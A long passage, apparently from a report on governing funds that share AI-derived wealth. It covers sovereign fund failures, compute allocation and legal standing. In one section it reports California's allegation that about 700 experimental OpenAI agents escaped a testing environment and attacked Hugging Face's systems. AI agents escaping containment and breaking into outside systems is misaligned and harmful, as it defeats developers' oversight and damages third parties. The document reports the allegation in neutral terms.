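The $1.2 billion was at most 4% of the LIA's assets, and the later fight over who ran the fund may have done more harm. Libya split between rival governments in 2014, and each backed its own chairman. Two claimants took turns occupying the Tripoli headquarters, and by May 2020 four people claimed to lead the fund, according to *Will the Real Sovereign Wealth Fund Please Stand Up?*, an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP. In 2015, English courts had put receivers (independent caretakers) in charge of some assets because it was unclear who had authority over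 them, according to Macfarlanes (2020), the law firm that represented the eventual winner. The receiverships ended only in December 2020, as the Libyan Investment Authority announced in *English Court rules in favour of Libya's sovereign wealth fund* (2020).

Two groups of trustees could easily both claim to be the lawful board after a disputed removal, even without a civil war. A charter can name the court that decides between them and limit the custodian to routine payments until the court rules.

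### 1MDB

1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) was a state investment company that Malaysia's government launched in 2009, mostly with borrowed money. The US Department of Justice estimates that officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from it by 2015. In its first large deal, 1MDB was supposed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with an oil company, but $700 million of that went to an account controlled by Low Taek Jho, a financier with no official position at 1MDB.

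Najib Razak was prime minister and finance minister, and he also chaired 1MDB's board of advisers. Major decisions needed the prime minister's written approval, so the official who should have checked the company on the public's behalf was directing it. Hundreds of millions of dollars reached Najib's own bank accounts. Goldman Sachs helped 1MDB raise $6.5 billion through bonds and earned about $600 million in fees, far more than banks usually charge for such work. A Goldman subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring to bribe officials.

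The warning signs appeared early. The chairman resigned within weeks of the first deal, and 1MDB replaced its auditor twice in its first five years. Its board had neither an auditor whom the managers couldn't dismiss nor a custodian to check that the $700 million was going to the joint venture. A charter can provide for both, and can also require the fund to publish a departing auditor's reasons for leaving, because honest auditors often leave before the public learns of any problem.

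Truman (2017), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Transparency and Accountability Explored*, points out that 1MDB was not strictly a sovereign wealth fund. It borrowed to invest, whereas most such funds invest money a government already has. The distinction matters less for theft than for investment risk, since a dishonest manager can steal borrowed money too.

### When a government or a founder takes the money

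A government can also take a fund's money openly and lawfully. Ireland began saving for future pensions in 2001, and the law barred withdrawals before 2025. When the country's banks were failing in 2009, parliament changed the law so that the finance minister could direct the pension fund to invest in them. Over the next two years the fund put €20.7 billion into two banks.

Irish ministers had a serious reason, because the collapse of the banks would have hurt future pensioners too. But the episode shows that a date in an ordinary law gives a fund little protection in an emergency. A ban on withdrawals also doesn't help if the government can choose the fund's investments. *Managing the public trust* (Bauer, 2014), a guide to funds built on oil, gas and mineral income, therefore recommends that domestic spending go through the national budget, where parliament can examine it. Azerbaijan, for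 instance, used its oil fund to pay directly for a railway, with less parliamentary oversight than normal spending would have had.

A charter for a public AI fund could let the government borrow from it in a declared emergency, but only up to a fixed share of its assets, with interest and a date for repayment. This rule may well last longer than a complete ban on borrowing, because a government in trouble has less reason to repeal it.

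In a company's own fund, the founder is the more likely raider, but creditors are also a danger. If a company that owns its benefit fund as an LLC goes bankrupt, its creditors can claim the value of the LLC along with the company's other assets. Diversification doesn't solve this, because creditors could also reach the bonds and index funds that the LLC had bought. Money that has to outlive the company needs to move to a trust or charity that the company doesn't own.

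### Norway's fund

Norway keeps the main jobs in its oil fund separate. The finance ministry acts as the owner and sets the investment limits, a unit of the central bank manages the money, and a supervisory council appointed by parliament chooses the auditor. The managers publish the name of every company they hold shares in, so a journalist can find a questionable investment without relying on a leak.

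Money leaves the fund only through the national budget. A guideline allows governments to spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, roughly its expected return after inflation. The government lowered the figure from 4% in 2017 because it expected smaller returns. If the fund were worth $2 trillion, a normal year's spending would be $60 billion. Governments may spend more in a recession, as they did during the pandemic in 2020, and less in good years.

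Political pressure on the fund has grown since 2025. That August its managers sold holdings in several Israeli companies, and the central bank excluded Caterpillar, an American manufacturer, over the use of its bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was "very troubled". In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers feared that the rules would eventually force the fund to sell its shares in technology giants such as Amazon and Microsoft. Campaigners have also pressed Norway to use more of its oil and gas wealth to help Ukraine.

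Ashby Monk, who studies long-term investors at Stanford University, says in *US sovereign wealth fund could be a game-changer* (2025) that even Norway's fund is subject to political influence. He thinks people accept it as a model because they are comfortable with Norwegian democracy. The events of 2025 support him. Parliament quickly suspended a rule that was about to become expensive, but it did so in public, and nobody took any money. For an American fund, Monk prefers the Canadian and New Zealand approach, in which politicians appoint the board after a selection committee has ruled out unsuitable candidates.

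A company fund could copy most of the Norwegian structure. The founder could set the investment limits, hire an outside firm to manage the money and let an enforcer choose the auditor. But Norwegian voters can also remove a government that raids the fund, and that check would be harder to copy.

### Does transparency protect a fund?

Most of the comparative research concerns transparency, because outsiders can measure it. Bauer's team studied 22 natural resource funds in 18 countries, states and provinces. Only about half of these governments released audits or published details of specific investments. The team identified 58 such funds worldwide and found half of them too secretive to study in full, so the worst failures may be missing from the evidence. The team recommends clear objectives, separate responsibilities, regular disclosure, independent oversight, and rules on deposits, withdrawals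 and investments.

Nauru had a natural resource fund, and politicians borrowed against it, yet the report's foreword suggests that creating one might have prevented the country's collapse. The report is more convincing when it warns that a fund does not improve a government's finances merely by existing, and that even the best rules may fail unless citizens keep pressing for them.

The main international standard is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary principles that sovereign funds agreed in 2008. They call for a clear legal framework, published rules on withdrawals, yearly audits and managers who can work independently of the owner. They are a useful checklist for a charter, but no outside body enforces them. Paul Rose (2019) notes in *The Political and Governance Risks of Sovereign Wealth* that compliance depends on the funds' own efforts. Bauer's team found that Kuwait, Qatar, Russia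 and others remained fairly opaque after their governments signed up.

Members report on their own compliance, so their answers can be too favorable. One principle is that professional and ethical standards should be clearly defined. The Nauru fund mainly replies that its committee and staff are "senior professionals who clearly understand" what their roles require. That may be true, but it isn't a code of conduct that an outsider could check.

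Edwin Truman's scoreboard is more independent, because he and his colleagues scored 60 funds on 33 points using public information. In 2015 the average was 62 out of 100. Norway scored 98, Libya 23 and Equatorial Guinea 11. The average for the 33 funds first scored for 2007 had risen from 51 to 67. Funds did well on regular audits (89) but worse on publishing them (58), naming specific investments (48) and having a policy on borrowing to invest (35). The cases of Nauru, Libya and 1MDB suggest that a charter should require all three.

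The scoreboard provides much less evidence about whether openness prevents losses. Truman found that funds with clearer lines of responsibility also disclosed more, but he drew both measures from the same public documents and did not examine how accountable the funds were in practice. Some funds may be both open and safe simply because their countries have honest governments. Rose adds that broad statistical conclusions about sovereign funds are risky because there are only a few dozen of them, each shaped by its own country.

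Politicians can still lawfully divert money from a fund with a high score. Alaska's fund scored 88, yet politicians easily cut the dividend the following year. The Irish fund that replaced the raided one scored 82. Openness is probably a better defence against theft, which depends on secrecy, than against a parliament that votes in public to spend the money.

Somebody also has to read what a fund publishes. *Creating a sovereign wealth fund in a corruption-riddled country* (2023), a study of the Philippines, argues that a fund should pay citizens directly so that they have a reason to watch it. Hughes went further, wanting Nauru's phosphate income to go to individuals and the government to fund itself from income tax. If people expect $1,000 each from a fund every October, they will notice when the money doesn't arrive, and a politician who took it would have to explain why.

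The evidence for this idea is thin. The Philippine study proposes a design but doesn't test it, and acknowledges that even the best design may fail in countries where little already restrains leaders. Truman could not find a reliable measure of domestic pressure on funds, so his statistics can't test the idea either. Alaskans watch their dividend closely, but the state constitution already protected the fund's capital, so it is hard to credit the dividend with keeping that capital safe. People who receive cash may also press for larger payments now instead of protecting the capital.

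The size of the payment also affects how closely beneficiaries watch a fund. Someone who stands to receive $9 once from a worldwide fund has almost no reason to read its accounts. A few hundred thousand displaced workers who each receive several thousand dollars a year are more likely to pay attention, especially if a union or another group can study the accounts for them.

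## Sharing compute instead of money

A fund can't save computing power for next year as it can shares or bonds. Processor time is usually measured in GPU-hours, after the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work. Ten GPUs running for ten hours supply 100 GPU-hours, which are lost if nobody uses them. A fund might still share compute because an AI company has donated it, the recipients can't buy it, or the founder wants people to own part of what produces AI's wealth.

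### Proposals and existing programmes

On a podcast in 2024, Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute". Everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. He thought a share in a very capable model might be worth more than money.

Altman returned to the idea this year but has not turned it into a plan. In April he said he now preferred "collective ownership" to cash payments from the state (IBTimes UK, *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia*). This ownership "could be in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted in nicolleweeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*). In May he again named universal basic compute and public wealth funds as alternatives to relying on cash alone (Knight, 2026, *Basic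 Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). OpenAI's April policy paper would also make access to advanced AI a basic right, like electricity, according to the Czech article *Jak změní AI práci v Česku?* (volny.centrum.cz), though a right to use AI is different from a share that people can sell.

Governments already give compute to researchers, who have little of their own. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines government supercomputers with donations from companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later (GovExec, 2026). Instead, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, awarded $35 million in September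 for a permanent operations centre. A group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Without such a law, the programme depends heavily on the NSF's priorities.

European countries pool their supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. A 2024 amendment to its rules created "AI Factories", which adapt those machines for training AI, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). India's government subsidises the hourly price of using chips in private data centres.

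Dennis and colleagues point out that most of these programmes are in rich countries. They suggest that states could share a pool of compute, much as they share the physics laboratory CERN, or that donors could subsidise developers in poorer countries. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks help pay for such compute and that independent reviewers check who gets it. It also recommends that users be able to move their work elsewhere, so that no supplier can lock them in. The global fund for AI that António Guterres has called for could run such a pool.

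### Why trustees can't wait

Suppose a fund owns 10,000 processors. A year has 8,760 hours, so the fund has 87.6 million processor-hours to give away. If people use the processors 60% of the time, the fund loses the other 40%:

10,000 × 8,760 × 0.4 = 35.04 million processor-hours a year

If an hour rents for $2, the loss is worth about $70 million. It is also more than ten times the 3.3 million GPU or node hours available to projects in the early NAIRR pilot, as estimated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. (A node is one machine, which may hold several GPUs.)

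Trustees sometimes have a good reason to delay paying out money, but they almost never have one to delay allocating processors, because unused hours are lost. If this fund invited applications on the day its processors arrived and took three months to choose, it would lose nearly 22 million hours before anyone started work. It should choose the first recipients before the machines arrive and keep a queue of less urgent jobs to fill the gaps. The National Research Platform, a network of American research computers, runs jobs from another research network when its machines are free and interrupts them when its own users need the machines. These jobs used 6.5 million hours of ordinary processor time in 2024, according to *The National Research Platform* (2025).

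The processors also lose value as better ones appear. If the rental price of this model falls by 30% a year, a full year's hours are worth $175 million in the first year but only $60 million in the fourth. A payout floor of 5% would therefore make no sense for compute. Trustees should try to use nearly all of it every year, and they need a separate cash reserve to replace the machines.

Renting compute avoids much of this trouble. The fund can keep its money invested until it has users, then buy more or less time as their needs change. It has to pay the supplier's profit margin, but that may well cost less than leaving its own machines idle.

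Trustees also have to decide what counts as use. If the 60% in the example refers to reserved time, and the processors are working for only half of that, the fund supplies 26.3 million useful hours and loses 61.3 million. The gap between reserved and working time can be very large. *NotebookOS* (2025) examined three months of interactive sessions, in which people keep a GPU while they write and test code. By the end, only about 15% of the reserved GPUs were active. A fund should therefore publish both reserved time and working time.

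Recipients need internet access, skilled staff and usable data as well as processors. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Cloud computing removes the need for a local data centre with its own power supply, but a hospital in Malawi with cloud credits still needs an engineer, usable patient records and permission to send them abroad. Researchers who responded to an early NAIRR consultation said that cleaning and preparing data took significant effort (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*).

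A new $100 million American programme deals with part of this problem by supporting up to ten regional computing hubs. States, universities, companies and philanthropists will provide the machines, and the National Science Foundation will pay for coordination, training and course development. An AI fund could likewise reserve part of its budget for engineers and teachers.

Some recipients may want compute for something dangerous, such as writing malware. Export rules may also bar the fund from sending advanced chips to some recipients' countries. Trustees therefore have to check who is using the compute and for what, which they rarely have to do when they give a family cash. Cloud access makes this easier because the fund can withdraw it, whereas it can't recall a chip it has shipped. But Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states or companies could use shared AI resources to pressure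 weaker countries. A charter can reduce this risk by listing the only reasons for which trustees may cut someone off.

### Results from public programmes

NAIRR has reached many people quickly for a new programme. By April 2025 it had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way, according to Antypas. By mid-2026 it had supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to Allen and Taufer. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one team that used it to train a model that identifies crop pests and another that used it to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

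Applicants for NAIRR Pilot resources write up to three pages, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. Applicants hear back within three months, setup takes another one to three weeks, and projects must finish within a year, according to Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*. A newer route for small trial projects offers a review within two weeks. Reviewing small projects faster is sensible because a mistake on one wastes little compute.

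The pilot was small by the standards of AI companies. CSET put its early capacity at roughly 5,000 of NVIDIA's widely used H100 chips. The total computing time allocated was probably enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A fund of similar size could help universities study and adapt AI models but could not compete with the companies that build the best ones.

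Relying on donations also made NAIRR's supply less certain. Antypas says the partnership with companies gave researchers a much richer choice than government machines alone would have. But by January 2026, the programme listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and NVIDIA as "on pause", according to Dahan and colleagues. A fund that depends on a company's spare compute should get a written promise of how much it will receive and long notice of any withdrawal, or a student may lose access halfway through her thesis.

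For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed the people who run and fund Britain's research computers. They concluded that slow human review limited access more than a shortage of hardware did. DiRAC, a service for physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges scientific merit separately from the need for compute, and results can take months.

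Operators said that allocation reviews took about 60 to 100 person-hours. Even at $100 an hour, that is at most $10,000 of labour, less than the $20,000 that the fund in the example would lose if all its processors sat idle for one hour. Trustees should therefore worry much more about delay than about reviewers' fees, and can pay for more reviewers if that speeds up decisions.

DiRAC discourages hoarding by cancelling unused credits every quarter. It also looks into small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. Such rules probably help, but they may encourage people to run pointless jobs at the end of the quarter.

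Nobody can easily compare how well these programmes use their machines. NAIRR reported in 2025 that 80% of its partners' resources were in use, but that doesn't mean the chips were busy 80% of the time. Zachariadis and colleagues also talked to officials about the UK's counterpart, the AI Research Resource, but could not get job records from any British operator on workable terms before their project ended.

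The available figures suggest that the 60% GPU use in the example is optimistic. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) gives an expected average of below 30% when each academic user has a separate machine. On the National Research Platform, average GPU use rose from 21% to 31% after the platform introduced reservations for one popular type of chip. Other changes may have contributed, but the increase suggests that better scheduling can recover a good deal of wasted time.

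Zachariadis and colleagues had no British records, so they ran simulations based on a year of jobs from Anvil, an American university supercomputer. When they replayed the real jobs, the machine was only about 25% busy under every scheduling rule they tried, because too few people wanted to use it at once. A fund in that position needs more users, and a better allocation method won't help.

In a simulation of a busier machine, the scheduling rules mattered more. Serving people in order of arrival led to an average wait of 113 minutes, while a simple rule based on job size cut this to 81. A near-optimal schedule computed with full knowledge of every job did no better on waiting time but slightly better on other measures.

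However, trustees should not maximise use without regard to waiting times. In another of the team's tests, settings chosen for short waits kept the machine 90.9% busy, with an average wait of 16.1 hours. Settings chosen for high use kept it 91.4% busy but lengthened the average wait to 17.6 hours. Trustees judged only on how busy the processors are have a reason to choose the longer wait, even though the machine does very little extra work.

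### Four ways to allocate compute

| Method | Trustees' discretion | Can recipients resell? | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | High, because reviewers compare projects | Normally no | Established researchers with time and help to apply |
| Lottery | Low once trustees have set the entry rules | Best not, or people will enter just to sell | Newcomers who would lose under expert review |
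| Equal tradable credits | Low, apart from the rules of the market | Yes | Everyone a little, and brokers who buy cheaply |
| Auction with proceeds shared | Low, apart from any minimum price and how to divide the proceeds | Rarely needed | Rich buyers get the compute and everyone else gets cash |

Expert review suits large projects, because someone has to judge whether a plan to use a million hours of computing time could work. Apart from delay, its main weakness is that it favours people who are already well supported. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the top tier of American research universities made up about 71% of users on shared national research computers between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also employ a large share of the researchers who need such machines, so the figures don't prove that reviewers were biased,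 and they predate NAIRR. But Allen and Taufer make a good case that preparing applications is harder for staff who teach a lot and have no office to help them.

A lottery is quicker and makes favouritism much harder. Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small grants by lottery among the applications that are good enough to fund. A compute fund could do the same for projects of up to, say, 5,000 hours. It would still need to check applications for dangerous uses before the draw, and a brilliant proposal would have no better chance than an adequate one.

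Equal tradable credits are closest to Altman's idea. If the fund divided its 87.6 million hours among about 340 million Americans, each would get roughly 15 minutes a year, worth about 50 cents. If it divided them among everyone on Earth, each person would get 39 seconds. Hardly anyone could use so little, so nearly everyone would have to sell or donate their share. To give every American one hour a day, the fund would need about 14 million processors running constantly.

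Trustees can achieve almost the same result as resellable credits, with less trouble, by auctioning the compute hours in bulk and dividing the money equally. Nobody then has to find a buyer for 15 minutes of processor time, and the trustees would probably get a better price than millions of people selling separately. Credits let people choose who uses the compute, but someone who wants to support cancer research can donate cash instead. Resale also makes it harder to keep compute away from dangerous users, so any market in credits needs an operator that checks buyers.

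Credits can work better among organisations than among individuals. Since 2005, Feeding America, a network of food banks, has given its members an internal currency to bid for donated food. Food banks that serve more poor people get more of the currency, and members can't exchange it for cash. A compute fund could give universities credits on the same basis, so that a poor college could outbid a rich one for the computing hours it most needs. The American research programme ACCESS already issues credits that researchers can spend on different machines, at exchange rates based on each machine's speed.

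A fund can combine methods. It could give half its hours to large projects after expert review and a fifth to small ones by lottery, then auction whatever nobody has booked a week ahead. The proceeds could pay for training.

### Compute, cash or access to a finished model

Like any gift in kind, compute is less flexible than cash. If a laid-off translator in Madrid gets a $500 compute credit and sells it for $400, the fund should have sold the compute and sent her the money.

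Compute is a better gift than money if the recipient can't buy compute at a reasonable price. Altman argued in March that if there isn't enough AI, it "kind of goes to rich people" or society makes central-planning decisions, which he thinks almost always go badly (Blaze Media, *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*). Allocating compute by expert review is a small example of such planning, but it may be better than leaving a university researcher to bid against an AI company, especially if her work could benefit people who will never pay her for it.

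Compute may also cost the donor very little. An AI company with idle processors at night might spend 15 cents on electricity to supply an hour of compute that would rent for $2. The recipient gets far more than 15 cents in cash would have bought. But the company might report a $2 gift and count it towards a payout floor. A charter should value donated compute at what it cost the company, and publish the market price separately.

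Altman's argument about owning "part of the productivity" depends on compute staying scarce. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models the income from owning compute. If a fixed stock of compute is one ordinary input among several, that income falls almost to zero as automation advances. If compute sets a hard limit on how much the economy can produce, the income rises, by 36% in the model's example.

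Altman's preferred answer to scarcity is to "flood the market" with AI, but if he succeeds, the credits people receive under universal basic compute will be worth much less. People will be able to use AI cheaply but will still have to pay rent. If compute stays scarce, the credits will hold their value, but shares in the companies that own the processors probably will too. Cash or a broad mix of shares is therefore a safer benefit than compute for most households.

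Many people who ask for compute need access to a finished model instead. A clinic in Malawi that wants to translate its leaflets needs a few dollars' worth of access to an existing model, not a processor. NAIRR offers both compute and model access, and its partners include Anthropic and OpenAI. Model access is also easier to share safely, because the company that runs the model can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Someone with processors can often remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model.

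Model access is not enough for people who want to change a model or study how it works. Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models work best for English speakers, so a developer in Malawi may need compute to adapt one to Chichewa. She may also be unwilling to let her country's public services depend on a foreign company that can raise its prices or withdraw.

A fund should also check that it isn't paying for something people already have. Dennis and colleagues observe that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are available in most countries. People who still can't use them may lack an internet connection or a suitable phone, and the fund would help them more by paying for those.

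If the founder sells AI models, free access to them is also advertising, and it may lead schools or clinics to depend on one supplier. The writer nicolleweeks warns more broadly that private safety nets could replace democratic citizenship with "corporate dependency". A voucher in dollars that people can spend with several competing providers would reduce the risk of dependence. The founder could not shrink the benefit by raising the price of its own model, and a clinic that found a better model could switch.

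## Settling disputes and deciding who can challenge the trustees

A clinic that loses its AI vouchers for no good reason needs somewhere to complain. A fund for eight billion people can't let all of them take it to court, but if nobody can, the trustees might ignore the charter. The founder has to decide who may bring a complaint, who hears it and what happens to the money in the meantime.

### The disputes a fund can face

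| Dispute | Example | What it can freeze or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Founder or donor against the fund | A donor argues that trustees have abandoned the purpose of the gift | Years of legal fees, and possibly a reorganisation of the fund |
| Beneficiaries against trustees | A laid-off worker argues that the fund wrongly refused her claim | Usually one payment, but a claim for everyone can stop a whole programme |
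| Trustees among themselves | Two groups each claim to be the lawful board | Every payment, because the bank doesn't know whose orders to follow |
| The state against the fund | An attorney general sues over waste, or over harm the company did | Penalties, or the removal of trustees |
| Outside creditors against the fund | A lender to the founder claims the fund's shares | The whole holding, until a court decides who owns it |

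The amount frozen can be much larger than the amount in dispute. In 2017 two Moldovan businessmen, Anatolie and Gabriel Stati, were trying to collect an arbitration award of about $500 million from Kazakhstan. They obtained court orders in Belgium and the Netherlands, and the bank holding the country's National Fund responded by freezing about $22 billion. A Belgian court later cut this to roughly the sum owed. A fund can reduce this risk by spreading its assets over several accounts and by having its custodian agree to freeze no more than a court order requires.

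### Who has standing

Standing is the legal right to bring a complaint before a court. The grandchildren in the earlier example have standing because Ruth holds the money for them in particular. For a charity, the attorney general has standing. In most American states, so do the charity's own trustees, anyone with a "special interest" in the charity, and sometimes the donor.

People do not usually have a special interest merely because a charity might help them. The former pupils of the Milton Hershey School, for example, did not have one. Courts are more willing to find a special interest when the people a charity might help form a small, distinct group. In 1990, an appeals court in Washington, DC, let poor elderly widows from one neighbourhood challenge a charity's plan to close a home meant for them. The beneficiaries of a fund for "humanity" are not a small, distinct group.

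Attorneys general have few staff to oversee charities. A 2016 survey by researchers at the Urban Institute and Columbia University counted about 355 full-time staff in state charity offices, for more than a million charities. Most attorneys general are elected, and many want higher office. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor in 2002 when he went to court to stop the Hershey trustees from selling the chocolate company. He may have been right about the sale, but he had a strong reason to side with local voters over the children the trust served, who might have gained from a safer fund.

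The public can ask an attorney general to act but can't force him to. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. He and his Delaware counterpart instead let OpenAI's nonprofit keep its stake and its control. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, urged Bonta to revisit the conditions he had agreed for OpenAI's restructuring.

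A fund set up as a company-owned LLC is even harder to challenge. The money in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund probably doesn't become a charitable asset until the fund gives it to a charity, so no official has a clear duty to watch how the fund spends it. A state could still use consumer protection law if the company misled people about its giving, but not if managers spent the money slowly or badly.

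### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and had given it about $38 million by 2020. In August 2024 he sued its leaders for turning a charity into a business. He said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Greg Brockman, another founder, had written in private notes in 2017 that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". But Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in 2018.

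The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed three claims that Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he lacked standing, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). But she let him sue as a donor. OpenAI objected that he had given through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds, and so no longer had a legal interest in the money. She replied that such a rule would greatly weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts. She also relied on a 1964 case in which California's Supreme Court saw no reason against "supplementing the Attorney General's power".

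Whether Musk had standing was a separate question from whether he had created a trust. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor can't stop a nonprofit from converting. Swift (2025) reported in *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* that OpenAI also accused Musk of trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general who had reviewed its restructuring.

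The trial in spring 2026 resolved none of these questions. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so it was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. Musk argued that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

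OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The verdict fits the part about delay, since the jury found that Musk had waited too long, but it does not establish that OpenAI kept its promises. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found a claim too late, so no court has decided whether anyone misused charitable assets.

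Musk said he would appeal. He normally can't until the court has decided the rest of the case, which includes competition claims, so he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that the judge had not granted this request when Musk answered OpenAI's counterclaims in August, and that Musk had filed no notice of appeal. According to MLex (2026), a federal judge from Alabama was mediating all the claims that had no final judgment. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. The trial it describes, set for March 2027 in Texas, is a separate competition case.

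The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) concludes that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was unusually well placed to try because he had standing, inside knowledge and almost unlimited money. But he also owned a rival company, which gave jurors a reason to doubt his motives. Few donors without a business interest would pay for such a case.

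The time limit for challenges is a particular problem when a fund changes gradually. If trustees move a few employees and a little property to a company each year, a donor may not see a breach until it is too late to challenge most of it. A charter can require a yearly notice of every change in the fund's control, purposes or major assets. Where the law allows, the time limit for challenging a change should start only when the trustees publish notice of it.

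### California's suit against the OpenAI Foundation

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls. The case concerns the company's conduct rather than the foundation's grants. In July, OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

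California argues that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, and the Florida Attorney General also named the foundation as a defendant.

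Controlling a company does not normally make its owner liable for what the company does. California will probably have to prove that the foundation itself did something wrong, or that the two organisations were not really separate. The overlap between their boards and the foundation's role in overseeing the company's safety practices could both help the state. Supervising the company closely may therefore expose the foundation to more legal risk than leaving the company alone would.

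The possible cost depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each one:

| What counts as a violation | Number | Penalty for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each time OpenAI admits losing control of its agents | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each action in the attack on Hugging Face | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each user whom OpenAI misled, if there were 10 million | 10,000,000 | $25 billion |

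The number of users is hypothetical, and a court would be very unlikely to impose the full penalty for each of them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. Even if the foundation wins its own part of the case, it will bear some of the company's losses because it owns about 26% of the shares. If the case reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation's stake would lose about $2.6 billion in value.

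Bonta is also responsible for protecting the foundation's charitable assets on the public's behalf, and a large penalty would reduce them. Court orders that made the company safer would cost the beneficiaries much less. A founder can limit the problem by splitting the fund into one body that controls the company and another that holds diversified assets and makes grants. If the second body had its own directors and no power over the company, a state would find it much harder to hold that body responsible for the company's conduct.

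The case also suggests that even a large public office can struggle to get information. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent and has published detailed reports. If the allegation is true, an outside enforcer with no power to demand documents would have little chance of getting the information it needs.

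### Cobell v. Salazar

For more than a century, the US government has run a trust for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans. From 1887, it divided many reservations into parcels for individual owners but kept the legal title. The Interior Department leased the land to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, and was supposed to pass the income to the owners through individual accounts.

The accounts became harder to run as owners died and their heirs inherited shares of the same parcel. By the 1980s one 40-acre tract had 439 owners. The tract earned $1,080 a year, and the government estimated that administering it cost $17,560 a year.

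Elouise Cobell, a banker and the treasurer of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, spent years asking officials where the money had gone. In 1996 she and four others sued on behalf of about 300,000 account holders. They first wanted an accounting, a statement of what the government had collected and paid out for each person. Congress had told the department in 1994 to account for the money.

The department couldn't do it because many records were missing or damaged, and others were scattered across the country. The Treasury destroyed 162 boxes of documents during the case and told the court only months later. In 1999 the judge, Royce Lamberth, held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce records, and then ruled that the government had breached its duties as trustee.

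The lawsuit also hurt the people it was meant to help. In 2001 an expert working for the court broke into the department's computers and set up a false trust account. Lamberth ordered the department to disconnect its systems from the internet, and tens of thousands of people went weeks or months without their payments. An appeals court took Lamberth off the case in 2006 because he no longer appeared impartial.

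His successor, James Robertson, decided in 2008 that a full accounting was impossible with the money Congress was likely to provide. He awarded the account holders $455.6 million. They had asked for about $47 billion. Without proper records, neither side could prove its figure. The appeals court threw out his award the next year and told the department to do the best accounting it could afford.

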